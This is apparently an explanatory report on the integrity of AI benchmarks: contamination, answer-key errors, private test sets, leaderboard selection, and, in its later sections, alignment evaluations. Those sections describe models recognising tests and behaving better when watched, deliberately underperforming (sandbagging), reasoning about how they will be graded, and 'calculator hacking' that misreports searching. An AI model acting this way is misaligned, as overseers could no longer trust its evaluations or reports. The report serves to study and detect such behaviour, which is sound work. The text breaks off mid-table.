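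An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by adding a third test that measures the same ability in a different format. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. The third test can't match the public benchmark's difficulty, so its raw score is little help in judging inflation. But if a new version of a model improves greatly on the public benchmark and hardly at all on the third test, the improvement is probably narrow.

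### Errors in the answer key

Comparing two sets also requires correct answer keys. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues published GSM8k-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8k. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many on the corrected version. When models are nearly perfect, many of their apparent errors are errors in the answer key, which can hide a real difference in ability.

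Errors in the answer key can also hide inflation. Suppose 5% of the public answers are wrong and all the fresh ones are right. A model that solves 96% of the problems and has no inflation will score about 91% on the public set and 96% on the fresh one. If its public score were inflated by five points, the two scores would be about equal.

Errors may be more common in new items than in old ones, because new items have had less scrutiny. For GSM1k, a second solver disagreed with the writer on about a third of the problems, even though these were school arithmetic. Without this check, wrong answers in the new set could have made every model score lower on it than on the original.

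Such errors are hard to find when the items are difficult even for experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they learned that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also accepted more than one answer to two problems that left a convention open.

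On a 50-item test, each error in the answer key can lower a model's score by two percentage points. Four such errors would match the largest drop in the published version of GSM1k. Before reporting a gap, an evaluator should therefore ask the item writers to recheck the questions that strong models failed. Rechecking only failures tends to raise the score, so the writers should also recheck some of the answers marked correct, and they should check the public set in the same way.

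Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and to benchmark material that had leaked into training data. The two faults can interact, because a model that has seen the solution may pass a test that requires a detail the task never mentions, while other models will usually fail it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the hidden requirements in its tests, the results of its leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items.

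## Private test sets and independent re-runs of AI benchmarks

Writing a faithful copy of a benchmark years later is hard, so some creators keep part of the test private from the start. Developers report scores on the public part, and an independent evaluator can test the same models on the private part.

An outside evaluator, such as a government institute, can also re-run the public items. This can expose a developer that reported only its best result or used unusual settings, but only unseen items can reveal that the public ones leaked.

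### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. The score for each completed level is the ratio of human moves to model moves, squared, so a model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%.

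The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the games into 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games, which it has to send to the developers' servers. It uses the fully private games for its own competition and shares them with very few partners. Although AI developers are among its donors, ARC Prize states that they get no privileged access to either private set.

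A score on ARC Prize's public games means little on its own. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize lists self-reported public scores on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* but warns that it can't vouch for them. Only results on the hidden test set count as ARC Prize verified.

The foundation also verifies selected open-source programs from outside researchers. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the public and semi-private sets are closer in difficulty in some versions than in others.

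The 3-point limit is too strict for a test of this size. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation tasks. If the semi-private set is equally large and hard, the gap between the two scores of an honest program that solves half the tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Such a program would exceed the 3-point limit nearly two-thirds of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 illustrates the problem, although the rule doesn't apply to commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model solved about 95% of the 120 public tasks at its highest reasoning setting and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. At a lower setting, it solved about 90% of the public tasks and scored 88.3% on the semi-private set. The model would therefore exceed the limit at the highest setting but not at the lower one. Even the larger gap, about 5 points, is only about 1.5 standard errors.

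ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem, because the foundation has described the relative difficulty of its sets in opposite ways. In its paper, dated April 2026, it calls the private games significantly harder than the public ones. In its current testing policy, it calls the public games harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That gap is expected if the private games are harder, but might suggest an inflated public score if they are easier. It could also be due to chance. If scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 5.5-point gap has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

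As with fresh copies, a lower score on the private set is only weak evidence that the public score is inflated until the evaluator has compared the two sets' difficulty using models that can't have trained on either.

### The same games with two harnesses

Differences between harnesses can produce even larger gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long records.

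OpenAI's score of 38.3% is 30.5 points higher than the official semi-private score of 7.8%. The harness accounts for 25 of those points, since a gap of that size appears on the public games alone. The remaining 5.5 points include any effects of differences in difficulty, chance and contamination.

ARC Prize now reports results from both types of harness. The standard one is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7%.

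News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW had made this comparison too. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

Running every model in the same harness keeps the conditions equal, but it can handicap a model trained to work differently. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer if the evaluator reports them and their cost, but he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

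The foundation's early experiments support that distinction. Researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on the others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers can thus tune a harness to particular test items even if the model has never trained on them.

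### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 form the main set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. Epoch AI runs the models on the problems, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it.

OpenAI's role became public only when the company announced its o3 model in December 2024. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that role and concedes that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about it. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train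 on the problems.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that this arrangement undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could use the problems to decide which abilities to work on, while other developers would need OpenAI's written permission to see them. Epoch AI's main safeguard is a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have.

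Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes which problems OpenAI had before a major revision in June 2026. OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve the other 53. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions. The other 20 Tier 4 problems were the only ones fully held out.

The table shows how OpenAI's models did on the problems whose solutions the company had and on the rest. The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count problems solved in at least one of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

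| Model | Problems | OpenAI had solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. But the held-out scores are most likely higher because those 20 problems are easier, which could also hide some inflation. For example, if a model without inflation would score 40 points higher on the held-out problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 30-point gap would imply 10 points of inflation on the others. Results from other developers' models could help settle this, since those developers had access to neither set of problems.

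In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Epoch AI reports that this difference is not significant. Because the smaller group has only 53 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about −5 to 25 points. The result is therefore compatible with both no score inflation and a large amount of it.

Errors in the answers make all these comparisons less reliable. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 12 corrections and seven removals in a tier that had 50 problems, including two public ones. Each of the 20 held-out problems is worth 5 percentage points, so unevenly spread errors could have created or hidden a gap in scores.

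Secrecy makes such errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check the problems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also objects that a private benchmark leaves its owner in sole control of access, updates and scoring. With a private test, readers who distrust a developer's score have to rely on the evaluator's.

### How the creators choose the items

Private items inherit any bias in how the creators selected them. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, has a public set and a private test set. Cruz and Aji write that developers can track their progress on the public questions and later request a test on the private ones.

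Wohnig and colleagues criticise the benchmark's creators for keeping only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against others of equal ability. If both parts of the benchmark went through the same filter, a model outside the five could have an unfair advantage on both, and its matching scores would not reveal it.

The filter also makes regression to the mean raise scores on a retest instead of lowering them. Some of the five models' failures were bad luck, so those models should do better when they answer the same questions again, even if nobody has improved them. A developer could mistake that rise for progress.

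This kind of filter can also concentrate errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong official answers, and all five models fail every one of those questions but only 20% of the sound ones. From every 100 submitted questions, the filter keeps 5 faulty ones and 19 sound ones, so about 21% of the final test is faulty. Reviewers can remove some of these errors, but only if they consider more than whether the models failed.

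SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, combines public tasks from open-source projects with private tasks that include code from companies' own products. AI developers are less likely to have trained on the company code, but that code may also use unfamiliar conventions or be harder to work with. A lower private score could mean that the model had seen the public projects in training, or that it handles unfamiliar code badly. A buyer who plans to use the model on their own company's code may care more about the private score, whatever the cause of the gap.

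### Llama 4 and the best of 27 versions

An independent test can also fail because the evaluator tests the wrong model. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. Visitors type a request, see responses from two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The Arena controls the comparison, and developers can't know the requests beforehand.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a high Arena ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked far lower when the Arena tested it. Meta had labelled the Arena entry as experimental, but anyone who chose Llama 4 because of the ranking got a different model from the one that earned it.

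This was a failed identity check, because Meta submitted a different model from the one it released. The gap between the two rankings is therefore not evidence of contamination. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Meta published the released model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an evaluator could have prevented the confusion by testing those.

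A developer can also inflate its ranking by testing many versions in private. Cruz and Aji cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that developers had tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and then disclosed only the best-scoring one.

If all 27 variants are equally good and chance moves their ratings by a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated one will average about 20 points above its true level. In practice, some variants are better than others. If true differences and chance each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated variant will average about 28 points above the mean, of which about 14 reflect a true difference. If the Arena tested that variant again, its rating should fall by about 14 points.

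The remaining 14 points may still exaggerate the model's general ability. The best variant may just be the one Chatbot Arena voters like most, for example because its answers are longer or friendlier. A retest with new voters on the same site would then confirm the rating, but a test of factual accuracy might not.

A retest can correct for lucky selection only if the developer didn't use the retest items to choose a version. An evaluator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, on which items, and whether the chosen version is the one it sells.

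### How a private set wears out

A matching private score is good evidence against contamination only if the private items were unseen, which becomes less certain each time they are used. The most direct risk is that the developer receives them during the test. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so even the 20 fully held-out Tier 4 problems passed through OpenAI's servers. From then on, their secrecy depended partly on how OpenAI handled its data, though this doesn't mean that anyone there looked at the problems or trained on them.

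ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain its semi-private items, and it turns off web search so that a model can't reveal them to other sites. It acknowledges that some items may still leak over time. For GPT-6 Astra alone, ARC Prize published results for six reasoning settings with each of the two harnesses, so the 55 games went through OpenAI's servers at least 12 times. Those runs cost about $360,000 at retail prices. Each cost more than $17,000, although the foundation's testing policy limits a run to $10,000.

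A private set can also become less reliable without anyone seeing its items, because every score gives the developer some information. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 private tasks. The best version will score about 59% on average, although its true level is 50%. Larger sets lose reliability more slowly. With 1,000 tasks, the best score would average about 53%.

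The problem gets worse if the developer uses each score to plan its next submission. An entrant who can see the questions but not the answers on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions could learn every correct answer in about 100 submissions by changing one answer each time and checking whether the total rises or falls. Real submissions reveal less, but a developer that keeps every change that raises its score on a private test set is slowly fitting the model to that set.

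Evaluators can slow this down by limiting submissions, publishing rounded scores and keeping a separate test set for the final result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a contest that scored entries on semi-private tasks during the competition and used fully private ones to decide the winners. Entrants could tune their programs to the semi-private tasks, but those scores didn't affect the final ranking. ARC Prize also tells commercial developers not to use its tests as a development tool.

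Training on similar puzzles is harder to prevent. Developers can have a model generate puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, then train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After enough rounds, few private puzzles of the same type will be new to the model. This is a form of the soft contamination described in the previous section. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the foundation believes this has happened, accidentally or deliberately, with the first two versions of its benchmark.

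ARC-AGI files represent colours as numbers, and in its reasoning Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number even though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This strongly suggests that the model's training data contained ARC-AGI material. It does not indicate that any private puzzle had leaked or how much the exposure raised the model's score.

The paper recommends private items that differ from anything public, so that training on lookalikes of public items is less useful. Such items show how a model handles unfamiliar problems, but checking a public score requires private items that closely match the public ones, so one private set can't serve both purposes well.

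ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores to check whether the semi-private set has been exposed. A narrowing gap may be a sign of exposure, but the gap also narrows when models solve nearly everything, as the best ones did on GSM1k. On ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 5 solved 395 of the 400 public tasks (98.8%) and scored 97.5% on the semi-private set, so its small gap is little help in judging exposure. The foundation therefore also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. This replaces items that may have been exposed, but it makes scores from different years no longer directly comparable.

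## Personality tests and alignment evaluations

Private test items guard against leaks, which is most of the protection a test of ability needs. Personality tests measure how someone usually behaves, and applicants can exaggerate their good qualities on new questions as easily as on old ones, even in front of a proctor. Alignment evaluations, which check whether an AI model is honest, stays within its limits and refuses harmful requests, have a similar weakness because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

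### What people can do and what they usually do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes him as saying that a typical-performance test investigates "not what the person can do but what he does". In 1988, Sackett and colleagues extended the distinction to performance at work. They argued that people show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best and have to concentrate only briefly.

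Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 students who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on two retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students tried harder, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on effort. Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern when MBA students rated one another's teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance.

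A proctor creates the conditions for maximum performance. This suits an ability test, where the employer wants to see the applicant's best, but not a test of typical behaviour, where the employer wants to know what the applicant will do on an ordinary day with nobody watching.

### Faking with and without a proctor

A personality questionnaire might list statements and ask applicants whether each one describes them. It has no correct answers to leak, but applicants can often guess which answers an employer would like, and a proctor can't tell whether an answer is true. Campion and colleagues explain that employers considered personality tests safer than ability tests for unproctored use because candidates can fake their answers with or without a proctor.

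Researchers can measure faking by retesting people when they no longer have a reason to fake. Glaze invited people who had taken a personality test online as job applicants to take it again at least a year later as research participants, when no job depended on the result. Both tests were unproctored. Glaze compared the 252 former applicants who agreed with 44 employees, who had first taken the test because their company wanted a profile of its staff. The table gives the average change in score at the retest, in standard deviations.

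| Trait | Former applicants | Employees | Extra fall among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.66 | −0.43 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.72 | −0.33 | 0.39 |
| Emotional stability | −0.72 | −0.11 | 0.61 |
| Extraversion | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.12 |

The table omits a fifth trait, openness, because Glaze's figures are inconsistent about whether it rose or fell. The extra fall was statistically significant for conscientiousness and emotional stability but not for the other two traits. The extra fall may understate the faking, since employees who take a test for their company also have some reason to look good. Carelessness at the retest probably doesn't explain the extra fall, because the same people improved on an ability test. Only about 3% of the people Glaze invited took part, and those who had faked most may have been less willing to return.

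Glaze compared these results with a meta-analysis of supervised tests by Birkeland and colleagues. On questionnaires designed to measure these traits, applicants scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than employees on conscientiousness and 0.72 higher on emotional stability. These differences are close to the drops in scores in Glaze's study and suggest that applicants fake a good deal under supervision.

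But Glaze's questionnaire was a different type, whose scales researchers had to regroup to fit the traits. On supervised tests of that type, the differences were only 0.15 and 0.24. Glaze notes that studies that test the same people twice usually find more faking than those that compare different people, which may explain the discrepancy. The comparison therefore can't rule out that supervision reduces faking somewhat.

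Individual flags are less reliable than these averages. Glaze counted a fall of more than one standard error as a sign of faking, and 34% of participants' conscientiousness scores fell by that much. About a fifth would have done so if the score changes had averaged zero with the same spread. In a similar study, Griffith and colleagues labelled between 22% and 49% of applicants as fakers on conscientiousness, depending on the margin of error they allowed.

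An employer can't easily copy Glaze's design, because applicants know that the job depends on any test they take during hiring. Supervising the retest doesn't remove their incentive to give answers that help them get hired.

### Chatbots and personality tests

Supervision at least stops test-takers from using a chatbot. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave two personality tests to four chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 faked better on average than 99.6% of students on the test that people find easy to fake, and better than 91.8% on the harder one.

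Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported less clear-cut results in a later study, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* They ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently outperform the adults. With coaching, it showed less bias on an overclaiming questionnaire, which is meant to catch people who claim knowledge they don't have. Both studies used models that are now old, so they probably understate how much help an applicant can get today.

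A supervised retest can reveal the chatbot's contribution but not the applicant's own faking. Suppose an applicant could raise a score by half a standard deviation when faking unaided and by a full standard deviation with a chatbot. The score would fall by half a standard deviation at the retest, and the employer would accept a result still too high by the same amount.

### Hidden prompts in alignment evaluations

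In a typical alignment evaluation, the evaluator gives a model requests or tasks and records how often its responses are acceptable. For example, the model might have to refuse a harmful request, admit that it failed at a task, or avoid changing a file without permission. Most current models can do all of these things. The evaluator wants to know how often they will, so the evaluation is a test of typical performance.

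A developer can train a model to respond well to known prompts without improving its behaviour much on others. Fresh prompts can reveal this, just as fresh questions can reveal contamination of a capability benchmark. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes practice prompts for its chatbot safety benchmark, AILuminate, but bases the official result on hidden prompts.

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of 1,000 practice prompts and 93% of 1,000 hidden ones. The 5-point gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance can't explain it. If the two sets are equally hard, the developer has probably fitted the model to the practice prompts.

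Equal scores are harder to interpret because a model that has never seen the hidden prompts may still recognise them as a test, much as an applicant recognises a new personality questionnaire. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

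Two of those tests were private, and GPT-5.2 recognised them too. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", so keeping the items secret doesn't prevent a model from recognising the test.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, in two main ways. They ask a model whether a record comes from a test, or they search its reasoning and answers for unprompted remarks about being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses both.

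*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

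The measurements depend on the method used. When Li and colleagues gave every model the same fixed set of questions, some scores were up to 0.08 lower than with questions chosen for each model, a difference of more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. Each model also tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use. A comparison between two models can therefore be misleading if the examples of real use come from different sources.

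A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. Unprompted remarks are better evidence of what a model considers during the test. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which found such remarks in up to a third of its runs of one type of alignment test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, which gives a rise from 20% to 80% over training.

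Later system cards describe the same problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made significantly more unprompted remarks about being evaluated than earlier models did. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, but the model doesn't always put this awareness into words, so a count of remarks gives only a lower limit on how often it is aware.

The remarks can also be ambiguous. OpenAI gives examples in which a model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", or uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. Such remarks are clearly about a grader, even if they don't show whether the model is treating its situation as a test or as training. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

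Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from several studies cited by Li and colleagues. Researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A model may behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

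### A perfect score on a constructed test

A dispute about GPT-6 Astra shows why this matters. OpenAI tested whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra probably recognised it as a test. In about half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. It also stayed within its limits in the other half, but it may have suspected a test there too, since models don't always mention their suspicions. The improvement from 48% to 0% could therefore mean that Astra behaves better than Sol, that it is better at recognising tests, or both.

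On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The update added that readers should consider the results together with OpenAI's findings on evaluation awareness.

### The gap between test-like and deployment-like behaviour

To find out whether a model behaves well only when tested, an evaluator has to observe it in conditions that resemble ordinary use. For an alignment evaluation, the score gap therefore compares two settings:

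gap = acceptable behaviour in test-like conditions − acceptable behaviour in deployment-like conditions

A positive gap means that the model behaves better when the situation looks like a test. If the two versions are otherwise equivalent, the size of the gap depends on how often the model recognises each one:

gap = (share of test-like items recognised − share of deployment-like items recognised) × effect of recognition

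Suppose a model behaves acceptably 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't, so recognition adds 9 points. If it recognises 95% of the test-like items and 5% of the deployment-like ones, its scores on the two versions differ by 0.90 × 9, or 8.1 points. If the deployment-like items are less convincing and the model recognises 60% of them, the gap shrinks to 3.2 points. If it recognises every item in both versions, the gap is zero, and the evaluator learns nothing about its behaviour in ordinary use.

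An evaluator should therefore measure how often the model recognises each version as a test before concluding anything from a small gap. The formula also assumes that the model is no more likely to recognise the hard items than the easy ones. If the most tempting requests look the most artificial, the model may behave well on the items where its ordinary behaviour would be worst, and the gap will be too small.

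The requests in the two versions must be similar too. Safety tests contain many prompts chosen because they were likely to cause failures, while most real conversations are harmless. A model could therefore fail far more often on the test than in real use even if it treats both the same way. It would be better to use the same requests in both settings.

Evaluators can't always make a test look like ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which people probably don't use models yet. A model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if everything else about the test is realistic.

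### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues made their deployment-like test from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

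The table compares GPT-5.2's awareness in OpenAI's conventional alignment tests with its awareness in real conversations.

| Sign of awareness | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies the record as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Mentions unprompted that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how it will be graded | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The rates for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on all three measures. The simulation therefore represents ordinary use much better than a conventional test does, though some difference may remain.

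OpenAI also compared the simulation's predictions with what models did after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts predicted it correctly 54% of the time on the same categories. But the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption was already fairly accurate because many rates had hardly changed.

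The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A test can therefore be inaccurate even when it looks like ordinary use to the model.

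Small tests also miss rare behaviour. At a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would contain no cases about 70% of the time, and a test of 10,000 would contain none about 3% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For behaviour this rare, a gap of zero may mean only that the sample was too small.

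### Realistic tests by outsiders

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, using its own users' conversations, so they count as unproctored. An independent evaluator would need similar conversations but normally can't access a developer's records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

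These errors are small enough that an outsider could detect large differences between models, but not a gap of a few percent. WildChat may also work less well for other developers' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT. For a proctored retest, a developer could give an independent evaluator recent conversations under strict privacy rules, although the evaluator would have to check that the developer hadn't chosen only favourable ones.

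Agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, are harder to test realistically. The result of each action depends on files, websites and other systems, and an evaluator can't give an untested model free access to the real ones. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. A third model, the judge, then compared real and simulated continuations of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would score 50%.

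Evaluators without a developer's records can make tests more realistic in other ways. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) have a simulator draft several possible next steps in a test. A copy of the tested model suggests how to make them more realistic, and the test continues with the most convincing one. For coding tasks, they also run the model inside the kind of agent software it would use in deployment. Both methods made the tests harder to distinguish from real use, but the first depends on the tested model giving honest advice about what looks artificial.

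*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from real agent sessions and continues them. A judge compares both the original sessions and the continuations with other real sessions. If the continuations seem less realistic than the originals, the test has probably added something artificial. Some of the comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

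### Sandbagging and gaps below zero

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes the score gap negative, because the model does worse in test-like conditions than in deployment-like ones.

Suppose a model solves 40% of 300 tasks that look like a test and 52% of 300 equally hard tasks that look like ordinary work. The gap is −12 points with a standard error of about 4, so z is about −3.0. A one-sided test for inflation would miss a gap in this direction no matter how large it was, but a two-sided test with the 1% threshold of 2.58 flags it.

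A two-sided test has less power in each direction than a one-sided test. If the true gap is three standard errors, a one-sided test in the right direction detects it about 75% of the time and a two-sided test about 66%. The evaluator can make up for this with about 15% more items. The two-sided threshold is also useful in alignment evaluations, because a model that thinks a situation is simulated may behave worse than it would in real use.

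A negative gap can have an innocent cause. Developers train models to refuse some requests on dangerous subjects, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than lack of ability. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts such refusals as successes to estimate the highest score the model could have achieved.

In the example above, suppose the model refused 30 of the test-like tasks and none of the others. Counting the refusals as successes raises its test-like score from 40% to 50% and reduces the gap to −2 points, which chance could easily explain. But the model might have failed some of those 30 tasks if it had tried them, so 50% is an upper limit. The evaluator should report both scores.

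Sandbagging could also distort the measurement of evaluation awareness. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, asking a model whether a record comes from a test works only if the model answers honestly, and neither they nor earlier researchers have tested that assumption. A model that hid its ability to recognise tests would make a test seem more realistic than it was, and the evaluator might then trust a gap of zero too much.

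## Supervising a model during a test

Supervising an AI model is harder than supervising a job applicant, because a model can run for hours, use software tools, and change while keeping the same name. The table lists what the evaluator has to control.

| What to control | What can go wrong | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer changes the model or its settings during the test | Run a fixed copy, or repeat some items to look for changes |
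| Tools and internet access | The model finds answers instead of working them out | Allow only listed tools, and block or record web traffic |
| Computing budget | Longer reasoning raises the score | Set the same limits as in the first test |
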